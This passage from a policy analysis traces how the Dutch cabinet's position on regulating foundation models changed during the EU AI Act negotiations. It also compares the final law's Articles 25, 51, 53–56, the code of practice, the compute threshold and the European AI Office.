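| Definition | The Council's, based on use | Clear and future-proof, with no stated preference |
| Transparency | More information along the supply chain | Requirements for all foundation models |
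| Reducing risk | Sometimes more effective in the specific system | Preferably a legal duty to analyse and reduce risks, at least for larger models that may pose systemic risks |
| Codes | One option | Insufficient alone; may spell out legal duties if enforcement is firm |
| Supervision | Audits and checks by supervisors are options | Firm, clearly organised European supervision |

The cabinet changed its position most on the duty to reduce risks. In October it saw advantages in applying this duty at the level of the system, but in December it preferred to place it on the developer of the model, at least for the largest models. It counted threats to public safety and human rights among the systemic risks. The change brought the Dutch position close to Spain's tiered approach and put it at odds with the three-country paper, which rejected both legal duties for foundation models and separate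 tiers.

The change on codes is harder to measure. In October, "mandatory self-regulation" could have meant a code used in place of the law, as in the three-country paper, or a code that filled in a legal requirement, which would fit the letter of 6 October and would still have been acceptable to the cabinet in December. The October answer leaves this open, but the cabinet settled the matter in December when it wrote that codes by themselves would not be enough.

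Much of the cabinet's position stayed the same. It had wanted transparency along the chain, requirements in the Act itself and some form of European supervision since early October. Van Huffelen had mentioned the risks of foundation models themselves on 18 October, two days before the answers that focused on systems. In December the cabinet still wanted definitions that would last and duties proportionate to the risk.

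The cabinet did not acknowledge any change. On 21 November, three days after the three-country paper, Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2023) told the house in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en de Staatssecretaris* that the Dutch position was "unchanged". They said there was much discussion in the Council about requirements for foundation models, but did not say who had started it. On 1 December the cabinet wrote that it "remained" in favour of regulation. That was true of regulation in general, but the wording obscured the cabinet's change of position on who should reduce the risks.

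No public document explains the move. In an internal note of 17 October, *Beantwoording SO-vragen informele Telecomraad 23 en 24 oktober in León* (2023), the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat advised Adriaansens to sign the October answers and recorded that three ministries had drafted them together. The note gives no reasons for the options on the list. The Spanish proposal may have made duties for the largest models look more realistic, or the three-country paper may have shown the cabinet what codes without sanctions would mean in practice. The cabinet may also have held this view for some time and stated it only because D66 asked directly.

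What the Dutch did in Brussels is no better documented. The answers went to the house on the day the member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a revised mandate for Spain. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* named France, Germany and Italy as the states that did not support the presidency's approach. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that Parliament's negotiators had offered to distinguish between models by criteria that the EU could update, and possibly to exempt models for basic research. Table.Media's *AI Act*, a report on ambassadors' talks before the trilogue, described France as opposed to tough rules and other countries as somewhat more flexible.

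Adriaansens and Van Huffelen told the house on 2 October that the cabinet would say, where possible, whether the Netherlands was in a majority or a blocking minority. The cabinet did not do this for foundation models in the papers of 21 November and 1 December. By then the house knew that the cabinet considered codes insufficient, but not whether the Dutch ambassador had argued against the French, German and Italian plan or had only declined to support it.

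## Where the positions parted and what the final law decided

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. They kept legal duties for foundation models, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed, but renamed the models "general-purpose AI models" and reserved the heaviest duties for the most capable ones. The Dutch cabinet had asked for a similar approach a week earlier, though the final law followed its arguments only in part.

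### Regulating models or uses

In its answers to the Tweede Kamer on 20 October 2023, the cabinet said it wanted the final law to close the gap in Parliament's text for unaltered general-purpose systems. The table shows how both drafts and the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2024), apply to the employer who ranks job applicants with an ordinary chatbot.

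| | Council's text | Parliament's text | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Becomes a provider and must meet the high-risk requirements | No high-risk duties, because the employer did not alter the chatbot | Becomes a provider if it changes the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one (Article 25) |
| Maker of the chatbot | Adapted high-risk requirements and a duty to help the employer, unless it excluded high-risk uses in good faith | No duty to help, because there is no new provider | Must give information and help, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one |
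| Developer of the model | No separate duties | Must reduce risks, check data and document the model, whatever its use | Must document the model and respect copyright; further duties if the model poses systemic risk |

Parliament's supporters could reply that their text covered the risk at its source. If a model ranks women lower because of what it learned in training, the developer can do more about it than a personnel department. But the developer cannot make sure that someone at the hiring company checks the ranking before rejecting an applicant, so the cabinet was right that duties on the model alone would not solve this part of the problem.

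The final law places duties on both. It defines a general-purpose AI model, as Parliament wanted, but the test is whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is close to the use-based definition the cabinet preferred in October.

Article 25 still has two weak spots. First, a chatbot maker that rules out high-risk uses in its terms owes no help to an employer who ignores them. The Council's draft required such an exclusion to be in good faith, but Article 25 does not. Second, the law defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in instructions and sales material, so an employer could argue that ranking applicants with a chatbot sold for "any office task" does not change its purpose. Article 25 mentions general-purpose systems, which suggests that the legislators meant to cover this employer, but the employer's position is still arguable.

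The employer's duties have not yet begun, because the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. Model developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The EU therefore began regulating models well before it regulates their use in hiring, although the three governments had wanted the emphasis on uses, as had the Dutch cabinet, to a lesser extent, in October 2023.

### Codes as a way to comply

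On 1 December 2023 the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that codes of practice could spell out legal requirements as long as there was also a firm enforcement mechanism. The final law works in roughly this way. Article 53 sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
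- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless they pose systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

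Article 56 provides for codes of practice that describe how to meet these duties. Until European technical standards are available, a developer may use a code to show that it complies. A developer that does not sign a code must still meet the duties and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

The final law clearly differs from the three-country plan because a company cannot escape its legal duty by leaving the code. A supporter of the plan could object that this makes less difference than it seems, since the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is so general that the code contains most of what a developer will do. A code is also easier to revise when the technology changes, which matters if a legislature needs three years to pass a law. The cabinet accepted the point about flexibility but objected to codes without a legal duty behind them.

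Independent experts drafted the first code, with about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act and three weeks before the duties took effect. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, as did Mistral, whose interests the French government had defended in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

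Meta's refusal to sign the code is a useful test of the Dutch condition. Under a purely voluntary code, a company that refused to sign would have had no obligations. Under the three-country plan, it would have had to publish a model card but would initially have faced no sanctions. Under the Act, Meta has the same duties as Google and must prove its compliance without relying on the code.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

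That first year without fines was a little like the observation period that France, Germany and Italy had proposed, except that the AI Act fixed in advance when sanctions would become possible. The enforcement mechanism is firm enough on paper to meet the Dutch condition, but in practice enforcement also depends on how readily the Commission uses its powers against companies with far more technical staff than it has.

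### Which models carry the heavier duties

The cabinet wanted a duty to analyse and reduce risks "in any case" for larger and more complex models that could cause systemic risks, but it did not say how large. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying three numbers: six, the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and the number of pieces of text in its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion such pieces, and the model uses 37 billion parameters at a time. The estimate is therefore

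6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or about a third of the threshold.

This example also shows the problem with the threshold, which is that the amount of computing used to train a model only indirectly measures what the model can do. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which came close to OpenAI's best publicly available model on several mathematics and programming tests. As developers learn to train more efficiently, dangerous abilities can appear below the threshold. Conversely, a model above the threshold that was exceptional in 2023 may be ordinary three years later. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the threshold by June 2025.

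The cabinet had warned in October 2023 that a definition based on technical features would become outdated, and a fixed number of operations has this weakness. But a developer can calculate the number before training is finished, whereas tests of a model's abilities come later and are open to dispute. The negotiators also made the threshold a presumption rather than a definition, so a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

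The definition of systemic risk in Article 3 is closer to the Dutch wording on public safety and human rights. It covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, as well as a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach. However, the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely through the products built on them. A small model that discriminates against job applicants may therefore violate their rights without posing a systemic risk under this definition.

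The code of practice narrows the focus further. It names four risks that signatories must always examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code gives them more discretion in assessing those risks. It is therefore firmer on public safety than on human rights, the two subjects the cabinet named in December 2023.

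### Duties on models and innovation

The cabinet claimed on 20 October 2023 that more transparency would not slow innovation by model developers and would make innovation easier for companies that build on their models. The PVV argued that any restriction would inevitably slow innovation. Neither offered a study, cost estimate or example.

The second half of the cabinet's claim is plausible. The small developers who spoke to officials that August said they wanted to know what data a model was trained on, and companies cannot easily build a safe product on a model they know little about. The first half is doubtful if taken literally. Documentation takes staff time, which is harder for a small developer to spare, and a public summary of training data may give competitors useful hints. The cabinet could have defended the weaker claim that these burdens are small compared with the cost of training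 a large model.

The government also made the claim only about transparency. By 1 December it favoured a duty to analyse and reduce risks too, which requires far more work, but its answers of that day do not estimate the cost. In April 2024 the VVD asked how companies could get clarity about the AI Act without more costs and paperwork. Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2024) answered on 6 May, in *Verslag informele Telecomraad 11 en 12 april 2024*, with a list of support measures, including sandboxes and information campaigns, but gave no figures.

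A cabinet paper from two months earlier gives a better reason to doubt that the AI Act is Europe's main problem. *Fiche* (Bruins Slot, 2024), which consists of the foreign minister's covering letter and an attached assessment, told the house that general-purpose models came mainly from outside the EU because investors there had spent billions on them. Smaller firms also found computing power very expensive. Europe was therefore already behind before any duties on models applied, which makes the duties an unlikely explanation for the gap. They could still do harm, since a region that is behind may be less able to afford extra costs.

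Money and computing power can also undermine the European independence that the three governments had hoped for and used to argue their case. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, a few weeks after the member states approved the AI Act. When GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the greens and Labour, asked about it, Adriaansens told the Tweede Kamer on 8 May that such investments could drive innovation. But the cabinet was concerned that a few established technology companies were becoming increasingly important in AI, and wanted to stop them from using their existing market power to dominate it.

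Events since August 2025 do not settle the matter. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral signed the code of practice the same month. In September, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. The duties on models evidently did not deter this investment, but nobody knows how much Mistral would have raised or released without them.

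Meta withheld some of its models from the EU from 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. The reported dispute was mainly about privacy law, which would have applied even without the AI Act. A fair test of the Act's effect would have to separate it from the effects of other laws and compare similar developers before and after the Act's duties began. It would also have to count gains for companies further down the supply chain.

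The cabinet itself wanted to wait for better evidence. On 8 May 2024 Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2024) called for an evaluation of all EU digital legislation, partly to remove unnecessary burdens. Nine days later, in answers to the Tweede Kamer, they proposed holding it in 2027 because the practical effects of the legislation would not be visible enough before then. According to these answers, the other member states supported including the request in the Council's conclusions. Waiting was sensible, but the cabinet had been less cautious in October 2023, when it confidently predicted the rules' effect on innovation before they existed.

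Later cabinets have broadly kept its position. In the 2025–2026 session, the cabinet endorsed a recommendation to keep the AI Act while doing more for European start-ups, according to a Tweede Kamer paper. In a letter of 6 March 2026, published by the Staten-Generaal (2026), the cabinet supported several changes in the Omnibus AI that would make compliance easier without weakening the law's aims, such as scrapping or simplifying some registration duties.

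### The Dutch vote for the final text

The EU's digital ministers met on 5 December 2023, the day before the last round of the trilogue. Spain, which held the presidency, told them that the main open issues were the bans, foundation models and general-purpose systems, and supervision. The Netherlands said it supported the presidency and hoped for a quick conclusion. Another group of states also backed it, while a few warned that too much regulation could disrupt innovation. Van Huffelen and Adriaansens described the meeting to the house seven weeks later in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 5 december 2023* (2024).

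This report is better evidence of the Dutch role in Brussels than anything the house had before the deal. Spain had written the tiered approach, and by supporting Spain at that moment, the Netherlands stood closer to it than to the three governments. But a state can back a presidency's efforts without endorsing each of its proposals, and the report does not record the Netherlands speaking about foundation models in particular.

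Van Huffelen and Adriaansens sent this report on 26 January 2024. They wrote that the political agreement "seems" to fit the Dutch aims well in broad terms, but that they could not yet assess it thoroughly because the text was unavailable. The EU institutions were still working out the details without the member states. That day, the Belgian presidency, which had succeeded Spain's, sent the ambassadors the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024).

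The ambassadors approved the text in Coreper a week later, on 2 February. The vote was unanimous, according to the German economics ministry, BMWK (2024), so the Netherlands voted in favour. The January letter suggests it did so because the text broadly fit Dutch aims, which is a credible explanation. The final text contained legal duties for all general-purpose models, heavier duties for the largest, European supervision, and the narrower exceptions for live facial recognition that the cabinet had sought. A vote against would have put all this at risk over smaller points, such as the human rights assessments by users.

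But the letter gave the house only a provisional judgement and did not say what the Netherlands had conceded. The same document is much more specific about the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. It goes through the Dutch demands, explains how the final text met them and concludes that the Netherlands had therefore agreed. The cabinet had also sent the house an explanation of the outcome on the European digital identity in October 2023, before that deal was final.

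France and Germany had more reservations about the AI Act than the Netherlands did. Agence Europe reported that in the weeks before the vote, both argued for looser requirements on some points, including the most powerful models. When the ambassadors approved the Act, they also gave the Commission several extra tasks. Table.Media wrote that Germany and France had asked the Commission to act on practical problems.

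The ministers formally adopted the law on 21 May 2024. The Dutch agenda for that meeting, dated 8 May, already referred to the "recently adopted" EU rules on AI.

### The European AI Office

The Commission decided on 24 January 2024 to set up a European AI Office, which came into being on 21 February. It is part of the Commission's department for digital policy and supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National authorities remain responsible for most AI systems. Dutch regulators can therefore check how an employer uses a chatbot to select staff, while the AI Office checks whether the developer of the underlying model has met its duties.

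Adriaansens gave the Tweede Kamer her assessment of the office on 8 May 2024. Unlike most papers on the AI Act, it did not carry Van Huffelen's name, though Adriaansens still wrote on behalf of the cabinet and another minister. She welcomed the office and wrote that the Netherlands had worked hard with other countries to have these models supervised at EU level. The models are large and complex, they can affect the whole Union, and supervising them requires scarce expertise and adequate funding. If each country supervised them itself, twenty-seven national regulators would have to compete for the same few specialists. The office would cost the Dutch budget nothing extra because an existing EU programme funded it.

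Her claim about the Dutch role has some support. In October 2023, before the deal, she told the house that the Netherlands and several other states were calling for European supervision of certain AI systems. Other governments and Parliament may still have contributed more to the result.

The AI Office also helps to carry out the EU's policy for promoting AI, so it may hesitate to fine European model developers or take their models off the market. The assessment does not address this conflict. Adriaansens counted the dual role as an advantage because supervision and promotion could draw on the same experts. In December 2023 the cabinet had asked for supervision that was firm and clearly organised. A separate agency would have been further removed from industrial policy, but it would have taken longer to build and might have struggled even more to find staff.

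Adriaansens also assured the House that the AI Office would not reduce the powers of national authorities over AI systems. The Commission later proposed changing that division in the Omnibus AI by giving the office exclusive power over certain systems, including those a company builds on its own model. In the letter of 6 March 2026, the cabinet then in office wanted this power adjusted where it conflicted with national supervision.
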